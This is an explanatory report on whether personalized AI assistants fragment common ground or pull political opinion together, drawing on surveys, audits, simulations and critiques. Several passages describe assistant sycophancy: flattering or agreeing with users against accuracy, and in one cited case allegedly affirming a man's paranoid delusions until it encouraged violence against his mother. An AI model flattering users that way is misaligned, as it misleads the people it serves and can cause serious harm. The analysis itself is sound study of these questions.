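# Could personalized AI assistants fragment or reshape shared political identity?

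## Shared political identity and how assistants tailor answers

Shared political identity is people's sense of belonging to one political community, usually a nation, with others they will never meet. A Norwegian who has never been to Tromsø still counts the people there as fellow citizens, pays taxes that build their roads, and accepts the result when they outvote her. Scholars disagree about where this sense comes from, and one tradition attributes much of it to the media. The political scientist Benedict Anderson argued in *Imagined Communities* (1983) that the daily newspaper helped people picture the nation, because each reader knew that thousands of strangers were reading the same pages that morning.

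AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. They are built on large language models, software that produces text by predicting what comes next. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) notes that, unlike older sources of political information, an assistant does not send the same content to a common audience and can draw on what the user has disclosed. Personalization means changing an answer according to what the user has told the system, or what the system has stored or inferred about the user. How it will affect shared political identity is an open question, and a hard one to discuss because people use "division" to mean several different things.

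### Common ground and common knowledge

Common ground means the facts, topics and events that most members of a public have come across. A fact meets the stricter standard of common knowledge when everyone in a group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose two neighbours, Marta and Jon, live near a bridge that the council plans to close. Each asks an assistant about the plans and reads that the bridge will shut on 1 June, but neither knows that the other has heard. If a protest is worth joining only when others turn up, both may stay at home. If the mayor had announced the closure at a meeting they both attended, each would have seen the other hear it.

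At that meeting, Marta blames the party in power, Jon blames the party that ran the council before, and they stop greeting each other in the street. The closure is common knowledge between them, but that hasn't helped their friendship. Partisan identity, the attachment to a party or political camp as a group one belongs to, has come between them. People often hold a partisan identity within a national one, but the partisan identity can also displace the national one.

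The privacy of conversations with assistants therefore matters separately from their personalization. If an assistant gave every citizen an identical answer, the public would have common ground, but it would not have common knowledge unless people also knew that everyone else was getting that answer.

### Fragmentation and the two kinds of polarization

Fragmentation is a loss of common ground among members of a public, whether or not their opinions grow more extreme. Researchers can measure it by checking how many people recognise the same events or how much their sources overlap. Ideological polarization means that people's policy positions move further apart, which shows up in their answers to questions about tax or immigration. Affective polarization means that dislike between political camps grows relative to people's warmth toward their own camp. Survey researchers often ask people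 to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and track the gap. If the average voter once rated her own party 75 and the rival 40, and now rates them 75 and 20, the gap has grown from 35 points to 55, though her views on tax may not have changed.

Any of these can change without the others. A country where half the people follow only sport and the other half only politics has little common ground but may still be calm. Two camps can watch the same debates every week and grow angrier each time.

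Studies of one of these outcomes are often cited as evidence about another. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which UK residents researched topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. It measured belief in true and false claims, trust, policy views and "extremism", defined as crossing the centre of the opinion scale, which is at least as much a measure of changing one's mind. Both groups gained similar amounts of knowledge. This is decent evidence that a short session with a 2024-era chatbot misled people no more than a search did. But the study did not measure how participants felt about the other side's voters, or whether any two participants came away with the same facts, so it cannot settle questions about affective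 polarization or fragmentation.

### How an answer comes to depend on the user

Two people who use the same version of an assistant usually reach the same model, with the same weights (the billions of numbers set in training), but the model receives different text for each of them. Before each reply, the product combines the developer's standing instructions, anything it has stored about the user, the conversation so far and the newest message into one long input. The model then produces its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything in that input. The software normally picks each piece at random from the likely candidates, so one person who asks the same question twice may get two different replies. An auditor therefore has to repeat a question many times before attributing a difference to the user.

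The simplest influence on an assistant's answer is the wording of the question. "What do immigrants cost the taxpayer?" and "What do immigrants contribute?" can both get accurate answers that have almost no facts in common. The language of the question also matters. In earlier work that Timoneda cites, Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English.

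An assistant's input includes the earlier turns of the conversation, so someone who mentions a hunting trip and a church supper before asking about gun control has unintentionally supplied context for the answer. Many assistants also offer custom instructions, a short text that the user writes once and the product adds to every conversation ("I'm a libertarian, keep it brief, skip the caveats"). The user chooses those words and can delete them. Stored memory is less visible. The product saves notes from past conversations, or searches old ones for relevant passages, and adds them to the input, so a remark about abortion in March may influence an answer about schools in October.

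A model can infer users' politics without being told. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two models posts from Debate.org and Reddit and asked whether each writer was a Republican or a Democrat. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy on which random guessing would score about 0.5 here and perfect guessing 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 0.61 when given a single Reddit text on a non-political topic. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers pooled each person's texts and kept the guesses the model had rated most confident. On Debate.org, posts about religion revealed the writer's party almost as reliably as posts about politics, while posts about sport, music and films revealed less. Words that hinted at a writer's party included "Taylor Swift" and "Tesla".

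The Reddit users' politics were probably easier to guess than the average citizen's, because their comments had won approval in strongly partisan forums. The researchers also asked for a guess outright, and a model that can guess a user's party does not necessarily use that guess when it answers. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are unlikely to be worse at guessing. The gain from pooling also matters for assistants with stored memory, because months of conversation give them far more to go on than one message.

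Timoneda expresses this dependence by writing a system's political behaviour as a policy π(e, s, τ | u, t), where u is the political identity the system infers from the conversation and t is the topic. In this notation, e is whether the system takes a position, s is which position it takes, and τ is what it conveys indirectly, for instance by how it phrases a refusal. If π is the same for every u, the user's politics make no difference. Accommodation is the case in which s moves toward u, meaning that the assistant shifts its stated position toward the political identity of the person asking. A system can also take the same stance with everyone it answers but refuse some people more often than others, which a test of stance alone would miss.

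A milder kind of tailoring leaves these terms unchanged. If a farmer and a nurse ask about the same budget, the farmer might read about farm subsidies and the nurse about hospital pay. Neither answer is slanted, but the farmer and the nurse have read less in common than two people who read the same front page.

### Why models tend to agree with people

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and it comes mainly from training. Once a model has learned to predict text and answer questions, as Timoneda describes, developers have it write four to nine answers to the same prompt, and human raters rank them from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and the developers adjust the assistant until its answers score highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose they pick the more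 agreeable of two equally accurate answers 55 times in 100. The reward model will then score agreement slightly higher, and a process that looked only for the top score would choose the agreeable answer every time. Developers limit this effect, but a small bias in the ratings can still become a strong habit in the model. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

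An assistant can be sycophantic with only a hint of what the user thinks, even without memory or a user profile. Memory lets it use that hint in later conversations. Developers have some control over this tendency, since companies write rules on how their models should handle political questions, and raters apply them. In Timoneda's tests, every system agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, but several held back on abortion, which suggests that restraint on politics is a choice developers make.

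### Three routes to difference

Personalization in the sense above means that one model answers people differently, but two people may also get different answers because they chose different models. In a 2026 survey of 2,137 UK adults, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, in *How AI is shaping elections*, found that 75.9% used ChatGPT, 29.7% Gemini and 27.2% Copilot. These shares total well over 100%, so many people use more than one, and for now most respondents have ChatGPT in common.

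The remaining route is that people ask different questions. A newspaper shows readers stories they didn't look for, such as a court ruling, whereas an assistant mostly responds to what the user brings up. Someone who never asks about the ruling may never hear of it from an assistant, even one that is neutral and treats everyone alike. The same has long been true of search engines. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its *Digital News Report 2026*, lists asking follow-up questions as the most common use of chatbots for news, at 42% of those who use them that way.

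The distinction between these routes matters for interpreting the evidence. An audit that tests one model with the same question under many invented identities measures only personalization. Under a rule against political profiling, people could still choose an assistant that suits them or ask only about what already interests them.

### How many people ask assistants about news and politics

Chatbot use for news is growing from a low base. According to the Reuters Institute, 10% of people across the countries it surveys used a chatbot for news each week in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It was also higher among people who were very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%), which the institute attributes to their greater interest in news. Chatbots have so far reached mainly people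 who already get plenty of news elsewhere, and any loss of common ground among people less interested in news has had little chance to appear.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Labow (2026) reported these figures in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, from a poll of 2,140 people by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In the pollster Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, 56% of 1,000 respondents in March 2026 never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who sometimes did. That is hard to reconcile with *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), which reported that about half of US adults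 use chatbots and about 42% of those users search for information with them, or roughly a fifth of all adults. Much of the gap probably comes from wording, since checking a rumour counts as political use in one poll and not in another.

Reported chatbot use also varied with the question within a single British survey. Just after the general election of July 2024, Luettgau and colleagues asked 2,499 eligible voters where they had got political information, and 9% named chatbots, against 54% for television. But 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, said they had used one to look into current affairs or political issues before the vote.

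In 2026, Yousefi and colleagues found that 20.3% of respondents named chatbots as a source, more than double the 9% of 2024. However, their sample was different, and 93.1% of it had used a chatbot, which looks high for the general public. In another poll, the think tank Demos similarly found that 20% of UK adults had used an AI chatbot or AI search for election information, Local Government Lawyer reported. The sample was 2,005 adults, questioned in the week before the May elections, according to Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*. The rise since 2024 looks real, though its size is uncertain.

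Studies also disagree about age. Yousefi and colleagues found no significant difference between age groups, perhaps because nearly everyone they asked was already a user. Luxton, Frelin and colleagues found a large difference in a survey before the Scottish Parliament election, reported in *From chatbots to the ballotbox*. Overall, 71% of respondents had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election, compared with nearly 90% of those over 65. About 7% had used one to help decide their vote, compared with 13% of 16- to 24-year-olds. Use varied less by party in the UK-wide survey, where between 21% and 24% of Reform UK, Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat supporters used chatbots for political information, as did 14% of Greens.

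### The rival answers

There are five competing views of how personalized assistants will affect shared political identity. The most pessimistic is that private, tailored answers will erode the common ground that newspapers and broadcasting supplied, and weaken people's sense of belonging to one nation. Others expect convergence, because a handful of similar models now answer hundreds of millions of people and may make their beliefs more alike. A third possibility is that people could sort politically, with the left settling on one assistant and the right on another, much as viewers did with cable news. Assistants might also help to build new shared identities, either because governments and movements use them to do so or because users become attached to groups that cut across the old ones. Sceptics think little will change, since people get their political identity mostly from family, religion,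 class and place, and ask their assistants mostly about other things.

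## The case that tailored assistants will dissolve common ground

The pessimistic view predates AI assistants and grew out of an optimistic one. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, imagined software that would read every newspaper, follow every broadcast and write a summary for a single reader, a paper "printed in an edition of one". He called it the Daily Me, and thought a reader might pay more for ten well-chosen pages of the *Boston Globe* than for a hundred ordinary ones.

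Negroponte didn't expect people to want a personalized newspaper all the time. On a Sunday afternoon they might prefer the Daily Us, a paper full of things they hadn't known would interest them. So he imagined a knob for turning personalization up and down, and a slider for moving the coverage of public affairs to the political left or right. Today's assistants come close to the software he described, and custom instructions let users make some of the same adjustments. But an assistant can also adapt to a reader who has never changed a setting.

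### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

*Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein, 2001) treated the same idea as a warning. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, argued that in a diverse democracy people should come across topics and opinions they would not have chosen, and most citizens should have some experiences in common. He thought individual choice would not reliably supply either. Newspapers, magazines and broadcasters, which he called general-interest intermediaries, had provided both. Someone who buys the paper for the football also sees a headline about the minimum wage, as do thousands of other readers that morning. Sunstein compared this to a public street, where a passer-by can't help noticing a protest.

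He gave three reasons for valuing shared experiences. People enjoy some events, such as a presidential debate, partly because so many others are watching. Shared events also give strangers something to talk about. Finally, shared experiences can lead people who would otherwise seem alien to one another to regard each other as fellow citizens, which helps explain why they send money after a disaster in a place they have never visited. This last reason connects common ground to shared political identity, and it depends on common knowledge, since viewers know that others are watching.

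Sunstein also worried about extremism. When like-minded people discuss an issue, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with, because they hear mostly arguments for one side and want the group to think well of them. Only the first reason applies to assistants, since someone alone with a chatbot may hear one-sided arguments but has no group to impress. His argument about lost experiences applies to assistants with much less adjustment.

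Sunstein's reader presumably knows that she is narrowing what she reads, but the activist Eli Pariser described software that does the narrowing for her. In *The Filter Bubble*, a 2011 interview with The Marginalian, he defined the filter bubble as the "personal universe of information" that personalized filters build around each user. He had assumed that Google showed everyone the same results until he and a friend compared theirs and found them almost entirely different. In a *New York Times* article that month, also titled *The Filter Bubble*, he gave the example of two people who each search for "Egypt" and may see different results. He was most troubled that users could not see the filtering happen.

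Thirteen years later, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study mostly by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, extended the worry to assistants. An assistant that training has made inclined to please, and that has access to a user's past behaviour, might give her partial or slanted answers that fit her worldview. She would grow surer of what she already believed and harder to correct. Across a whole society, the result could be "epistemic fragmentation", in which people hold conflicting pictures of reality and do not engage with each other's beliefs.

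That is worse than a loss of common ground, since two people can know different things without contradicting each other. Google sells assistants, so its researchers had no commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. But Gabriel and colleagues say only that this could happen, and they reason largely from earlier technologies. They acknowledge recent studies in which social media algorithms changed what people saw without measurably changing their political beliefs. They also list the opposite risk, that relying on assistants will make the information people see more uniform.

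### The argument step by step

Put together, these writers supply an argument with four premises:

1. Answers are private. An assistant replies to one person, and nobody else reads the reply.
2. Answers adapt. What the assistant writes depends on what it has learned or guessed about that person.
3. Assistants replace the shared page. People turn to them instead of to newspapers and broadcasts that many others also follow.
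4. Nobody can see what the assistant told anyone else.

Citizens will therefore have fewer facts in common and be less able to assume that others know the facts they do share.

The first premise describes how the products normally work, and few people dispute it. The second and third are empirical claims. The section on whether assistants answer politically different people differently tests the second, and the section on whether people who use assistants have less information in common looks for the loss that the third predicts. The third is the weakest of the four for now, since only 1% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey called AI their main source of news.

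The fourth premise is easy to underrate. A *Guardian* reader can buy a *Telegraph* to see what its readers are being told, but she can't look up what an assistant told her neighbour yesterday. Even if he showed her the conversation, it would be one among millions. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* makes a related point about commerce, that users can't check whether a company has tilted answers toward a product because they have no access to its training data. Researchers can pose as invented users and compare the replies, but an invented user lacks the months of real conversation that an assistant could draw on.

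Adaptation and replacement would shrink common ground, while privacy and invisibility would weaken common knowledge, so an audit that found no political tailoring would undercut only part of the argument. People who make the argument also tend to assume that common ground was helping to hold the nation together. The section on newspapers, radio and television tests that assumption against history.

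One early objection to the second premise no longer holds. In *Whose Republic?*, a 2002 review of Sunstein's book *Republic.com*, the law professor Anupam Chander pointed out that web filters of the day matched keywords and could not recognise sarcasm or a point of view. A reader could ask for news about the Middle East but not for news that agreed with her. Chander thought this would probably remain true until the next revolution in artificial intelligence. Models can now guess a stranger's party from his comments about religion, as Lee and colleagues found, and can write in any political voice on request.

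### The advertising incentive

A model that can tailor its politics need not do so, and companies already train theirs to hold back on subjects such as abortion. Pessimists therefore have to explain why that restraint would fail. Brady and Finkel, Northwestern University professors who study political division, give advertising as the reason in their June 2026 opinion article, *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*.

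The argument starts with Facebook, which began sorting its feed by popularity in 2009 to keep people on the site and sell more advertising. On this account, nobody at the company intended to polarize users, but divisive posts held attention, so the feed favoured them. Users who got likes for outrage then learned to post more of it.

Brady and Finkel expect chatbots to repeat the pattern. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and by February hundreds of millions of users on the free tier could see them. They argue that once revenue depends on attention, many small design decisions will favor whatever brings people back, which is seldom a challenge to their opinions. Assistants already tend to be sycophantic. With advertising adding to that tendency, a user could spend long, pleasant sessions having her grievances confirmed and come away thinking less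 of everyone who disagrees.

They reply that in the studies where chatbots moderated people's views, researchers had built the chatbots to challenge people. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes one such study, by Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel, in which 1,035 US adults discussed a strongly held political position with a chatbot. All three versions of the chatbot argued against the participant, and the one that also listened and asked questions left people less extreme and less hostile to their opponents. This shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to disagree well, but it is weak evidence about an ordinary assistant without that instruction.

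The evidence for the advertising mechanism itself is thinner. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a test by Brady and Finkel on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election, in which an algorithm that ranked posts by engagement amplified moral and emotional content. But a feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, and outrage spreads there because an audience rewards it, while a private chat has no audience. The analogy between feeds and chatbots holds only for flattery, and the article cites no data showing that people use a chatbot for longer when it agrees with their politics.

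A survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, offers evidence for both sides. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, talking to AI was nearly three times less likely than social media to make people doubt their beliefs, which fits the pessimists' account. Yet 77% wished that AI did a better job of offering other viewpoints and corrections. If people act on that wish, a company that wants them to return has a reason to challenge them. They may not act on it, since people don't always choose what they say they want in surveys.

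### Publics that can recognise themselves

Farrell and Han (2025) argue in *AI and Democratic Publics* that democracy depends on lasting groups as well as on what people know and believe. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they define a public as a changing relationship between people and the "feedback loops" that let them understand themselves as a collective and act as one. Through loops such as meetings, elections, opinion polls and news coverage, people learn what others want, adjust their own aims, and see the group respond. People can accept losing an election if they expect to keep taking part in politics alongside the winners.

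Their main example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota whose members include Muslim centres, childcare providers, churches and working-class white people in rural areas. When the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the group's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition, its Black barbershops and part of its rural base approved. The coalition survived, and a year later it helped to pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority. Farrell and Han credit years of practice at negotiation, including a four-hour meeting of organisers every other Monday.

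This is one favourable case, and the account comes largely from the group's former director, but it identifies a loss that a test of knowledge would miss. If every member of ISAIAH had asked an assistant about the ruling and received an excellent answer, they would all have understood it, but nobody would have had to sit across the table from someone who was glad of it.

Farrell and Han apply the idea first to microtargeting, in which campaigns send each group of voters its own appeal. They argue that this may win votes but leaves supporters with little sense of common purpose, so the coalition can split when an issue divides them. A tailored assistant could have a similar effect without any campaign behind it. Farrell and Han do not claim that it will, and they leave the effect of language models on publics as a question for research. A nation also works differently from a coalition, since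 most of its members never meet.

### Replies from the companies

Brady and Finkel worry that a business that depends on attention will shape its product to hold it. They argue that OpenAI's public response to concerns about advertising, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you," misses the point because the two never accused advertisers of editing answers.

Another of OpenAI's promises addresses that concern more directly. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that the company says it "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and has committed to keeping ads away from politics and health. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, people can also avoid ads by paying for an ad-free plan or by using a free version with fewer daily messages. If OpenAI keeps its word on time spent, the mechanism that Brady and Finkel describe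 would be much weaker. But outsiders cannot easily check whether it does, and more conversations create more places to put ads, whatever the engineers optimize for.

OpenAI's advertising revenue has grown quickly since their article, which put it above $100 million a year at the pace of the first six weeks. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gave a pace of $1 billion a year at the end of August. By late October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads ran in 89 countries and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports the latest pace, $3 billion a year, from OpenAI's finance chief, though it follows a spike on Cyber Monday and may not last. At that pace, ads bring in about $2.50 a year per weekly user. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions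 and business customers, so it does not depend on advertising as Facebook did.

Competition might also restrain the companies, since a user who suspects flattery can pay for a product without ads. AIChief's *OpenAI COO expect an evolving ad strategy* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Super Bowl commercials by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, by accusing it of selling an expensive product to "rich people". He argued that everyone deserves free access. If he is right about who pays, any effect of advertising would fall mainly on people with less money.

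Charging for an assistant does not remove the incentive to please users, either. Raters reward agreement during training whether or not the assistant carries ads, and subscribers can cancel just as free users can leave. Subscribers who use an assistant for work have a strong interest in accuracy, because a wrong figure in a contract costs them money. But a wrong belief about immigration does an individual voter almost no harm, so market pressure for accuracy is probably weakest on politics.

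### Whose common ground?

Other critics are less worried about losing the shared page. In *Shaking Hands*, a 2001 reply to Sunstein, the sociologist Schudson agreed that a public sphere matters but thought the alarm was exaggerated, because people also get common experience from everyday life. An assistant does not change encounters at the school gate or in the bus queue, at least directly.

Chander went further, writing that American mass media had offered members of minorities a "Daily Them", a picture of society that centred on the majority and showed everyone else rarely and badly. Sunstein had suggested that Israel's old policy of a single television channel helped democracy by giving everyone the same things to discuss. Chander wondered whether Israel's Muslim and Christian citizens would agree. His point weakens the pessimists' nostalgia for shared media more than their prediction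 about losing common ground, because people who lose common ground that served them badly can still find it harder to act together.

Gârbacea (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Developers merge many raters' judgements into a single reward signal, which fits the model to an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct with everyone. A user in the minority on several such preferences gets a model that suits her badly on all of them. The raters are also disproportionately Western, educated and English-speaking, so a uniform assistant would create common ground partly by spreading their norms.

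Gârbacea accepts that shared reality and common knowledge might erode if everyone used a differently tailored system. Her remedy is "bounded personalization", in which developers would let tone, format and level of detail vary freely, allow tailoring on subjects that involve values only with safeguards, and keep facts and safety rules the same for everyone. They would also make sure that users still saw opposing views.

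That would do much to address the fear of conflicting realities that Gabriel and colleagues describe. It does less to preserve common ground, because Gârbacea allows emphasis to vary, and accurate answers with different emphases still leave people knowing different facts.

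## The case that assistants will pull opinion together

In *Pro-social media*, an essay from early 2026, the journalist Dylan Matthews expects the same products to have the opposite effect. He classifies media by how they affect a population's sense of reality. A diverging medium gives people more varied opinions and factual claims than they had before, and they come to disagree more about what is true, while a converging medium gives them more similar material, and their sense of reality becomes more alike.

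Matthews's main historical example of a medium that drives opinion apart is the printing press in sixteenth-century Europe. Printing let Lutherans spread their ideas on a scale that earlier dissenters, such as the Hussites and the Lollards, never reached. Matthews also draws on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's point that few readers could compare texts side by side while scribes copied every book by hand. Printing made books plentiful enough to compare, and readers noticed the contradictions. The Catholic Church could eventually match the Lutherans' presses, but it couldn't stop readers from comparing texts.

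His example of a converging medium is network television news in the United States from the 1950s to the 1990s. Viewers had NBC, ABC and CBS, and no cable news channel competed with them before the 1980s. With so few rivals, each network did best by appealing to nearly everyone, so their programmes grew alike, whereas a channel with dozens of rivals gains by being different. The networks also relied heavily on politicians, diplomats and official spokesmen, which made it look as though everyone who mattered held roughly the same views.

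Matthews admits that the scheme leaves out a lot. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* notes that printing also concentrated England's book trade in London, Oxford and Cambridge, and that the modern state depended on cheap printed text for its standard laws, records and currency. Radio also fits the scheme poorly. A commenter on Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) pointed out that American radio served small audiences well because its programmes could cost less than television, whereas British law allowed only the BBC to run a radio station until the 1970s. Licensing and ownership therefore probably affect the range of voices as much as the medium does.

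### Why Matthews groups assistants with television

His main example is Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good in her car, and Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. When users of his social network, X, asked Grok about this, it answered that she had not. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers, with perhaps a few more caveats.

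He expects this for two reasons. Developers train their models on very similar text, so the models seldom differ over something as basic as what a picture shows. An assistant is also a central system that behaves in nearly the same way for everyone until the user adds context, whereas a social media feed selects posts for each user. He cites an internal OpenAI study that found about half of ChatGPT use consists of asking for information, which means many people encounter the shared version of the system.

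Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) describes a larger study that supports the first reason. It covered more than 1.6 million requests in which X users asked Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity, to check a claim. The two chatbots agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a small fraction. Grok also agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, although that result came from Grok's developer interface, not the version people use on X. Grok rated posts from Republican accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic ones, which would be surprising if Musk's politics determined its answers.

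The second reason is weaker, because it holds only "until the user adds context," and that can happen without any effort from the user. Matthews is thinking of enthusiasts who write long instruction files for twenty coding agents at once, and he is right that few people do this. But an assistant with stored memory collects context even from people who have never opened the settings. As models get better at using what they remember, fewer conversations will start with the blank slate his argument depends on.

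Matthews says sycophancy gives him the most pause. In the worst cases, an assistant comes to support a user's delusions, so that the user's experience has almost nothing in common with anyone else's. Vox cites a man who told ChatGPT about his paranoid beliefs for months until it began to affirm them, allegedly encouraging him to kill his mother. A new user who asked whether his mother was poisoning him would not normally get a yes. Matthews suspects, but says he doesn't know, that such spirals affect a minority of users after very long conversations and that the prospect of large payouts will push companies to train the tendency away.

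The Grok example is also limited because Grok's replies on X appear in a public thread, where Musk's supporters and critics can read the same answer and see each other reading it. This creates some common knowledge that private conversations with other assistants do not.

### Experts and incentives

If assistants do bring people's beliefs together, the experts' version of events will prevail, the philosopher Dan Williams argued in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026). On his account, social media moved power from experts and established gatekeepers to the public, and language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Chris Roper quotes that line as Williams's central claim in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

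Williams thinks assistants may do this better than experts. They can answer a person's particular doubts about vaccines for as long as she likes, and they stay polite. People often hear condescension when a professor corrects them, especially in front of others, and conceding the point means losing face. They can concede to a chatbot without that embarrassment. Williams compares assistants to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann once proposed, which would gather facts scientifically and explain them to citizens and officials. He suggests that Silicon Valley has built something similar by accident while pursuing profit.

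Williams argues that companies selling expert-level intelligence have reason to avoid partisan or false answers, which would also bring legal trouble. Brady and Finkel took almost the reverse view of the profit motive in the Miami Herald, warning that advertising would reward flattery. A company could in principle offer accurate answers to businesses that pay for them and comforting ones to everyone else, but Vox doubts that this would work, because political bias in a model's answers tends to damage its other abilities.

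That may be true of bias on matters of fact. Flattery and emphasis are easier to adjust, because a company can give the same model different standing instructions in its consumer app and its business product.

Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative". According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, he says the strongest influence on his belief is his own extensive use of language models, compared with other sources of information. A philosopher who asks careful questions and checks the answers is not a typical user, so his experience is a poor guide to what happens when someone angry about immigration asks a leading question.

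Convergence on this scale also requires people to use assistants in place of their feeds. Alex Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, says the benefit goes to people who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling. He cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which 42% of US adults used chatbots to search for information, though McQue applied that percentage to chatbot users only. Under either reading, the figure does not show how many people use chatbots to follow politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will keep consuming little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and that AI is more likely to reinforce their habits than to change them.

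### Burn-Murdoch's simulated conversations

The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure the effect in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in March 2026. The year before, he had used the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans, to show that the radical right and left are over-represented among people who post on social media. He now applied the same data, which contained tens of thousands of answers about policy and social beliefs, to chatbots.

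According to Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch had each chatbot discuss 61 topics from the survey with simulated users, several times per topic. The simulated users were language models playing citizens. Half had no political background, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. He then assigned the simulated users to chatbots using YouGov polling on which partisans prefer which assistant, so that the mix of users was closer to the real one.

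He found that every chatbot moved people away from the most extreme positions. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pushed toward the centre-left by similar amounts, so most people moved slightly left and those on the far left became more moderate. Grok pushed toward the centre-right, so most people moved right but conservative hardliners moved toward the middle. On average, hardliners on both sides moved toward the centre even when the chatbot knew their politics. The chatbots almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, beliefs that are over-represented among people who post on social media.

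The conversations alone could not show how far a person's opinion would move, since no people took part. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, described how Burn-Murdoch filled the gap in a critique for UnHerd (2026). He averaged the user's starting position with the chatbot's, giving them unequal weights:

new opinion = 0.8 × starting opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Take an invented scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and suppose that one chatbot answers everyone at −2 and another answers everyone at +4. The formula gives these results:

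| Starting opinion | After the chatbot at −2 | After the chatbot at +4 |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | −7.6 | −6.4 |
| 0 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| +9 | +6.8 | +8.0 |

The right-hand column shows how Grok can push most people to the right and still moderate conservative hardliners. Someone at +9 who hears an answer at +4 moves to +8. But much of the headline result follows from the formula itself. A person at the end of the scale can only stay put or move inward, whatever the chatbot's politics. And if a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, even an extreme one, the formula shrinks the distance between any two of its users by a fifth.

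The size of the movement therefore depends on the 20% weight, and Rosen-Birch argues that Burn-Murdoch had no good basis for it. Burn-Murdoch had cited a December 2025 study in *Science*, by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, which tested how far chatbots could move people when instructed to persuade them. Rosen-Birch objects that the study does not imply that everyone shifts a fifth of the way toward an ordinary assistant's position. If the true weight were 5%, every movement in the table would be a quarter as large.

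He also objects that nobody has shown that a language model is a good stand-in for a person, since models tend to be agreeable and seek consensus. This affects the measure of opinion change less than it might seem, because the formula ignores whether the simulated user was persuaded. The larger concern is the chatbot's replies. A real hardliner may be sarcastic, change the subject, or bring months of stored conversations, and any of these could lead the chatbot to answer differently than it did to a polite imitation.

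Rosen-Birch goes too far when he accuses Burn-Murdoch of "completely ignoring" sycophancy, since half of the simulated users had personas so that the chatbots could respond to their politics. If a chatbot had simply repeated each user's view, the formula would have produced no movement. The analysis therefore does show that chatbots told about a hardliner's politics did not fully adopt them, but it is much weaker evidence of how far real voters will move.

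*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, criticizes the scale. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky, its author concluded that the survey questions were meant to accentuate differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the "far left" end was roughly where Barack Obama stood. If he is right, moving people away from that end would hardly count as moving them away from extremism. He also asks why opinion in the charts still clusters toward the two sides after the conversations instead of forming a single peak in the middle. The 80% weight on people's starting views largely explains this.

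He also objects that the phrase "moderate and expert-aligned" conflates two different things. Traditional media tried to be moderate on climate change by giving airtime to lobbyists and sceptics, which moved their coverage away from expert opinion. An assistant that follows the evidence will sometimes have to take a position far from the midpoint between the parties.

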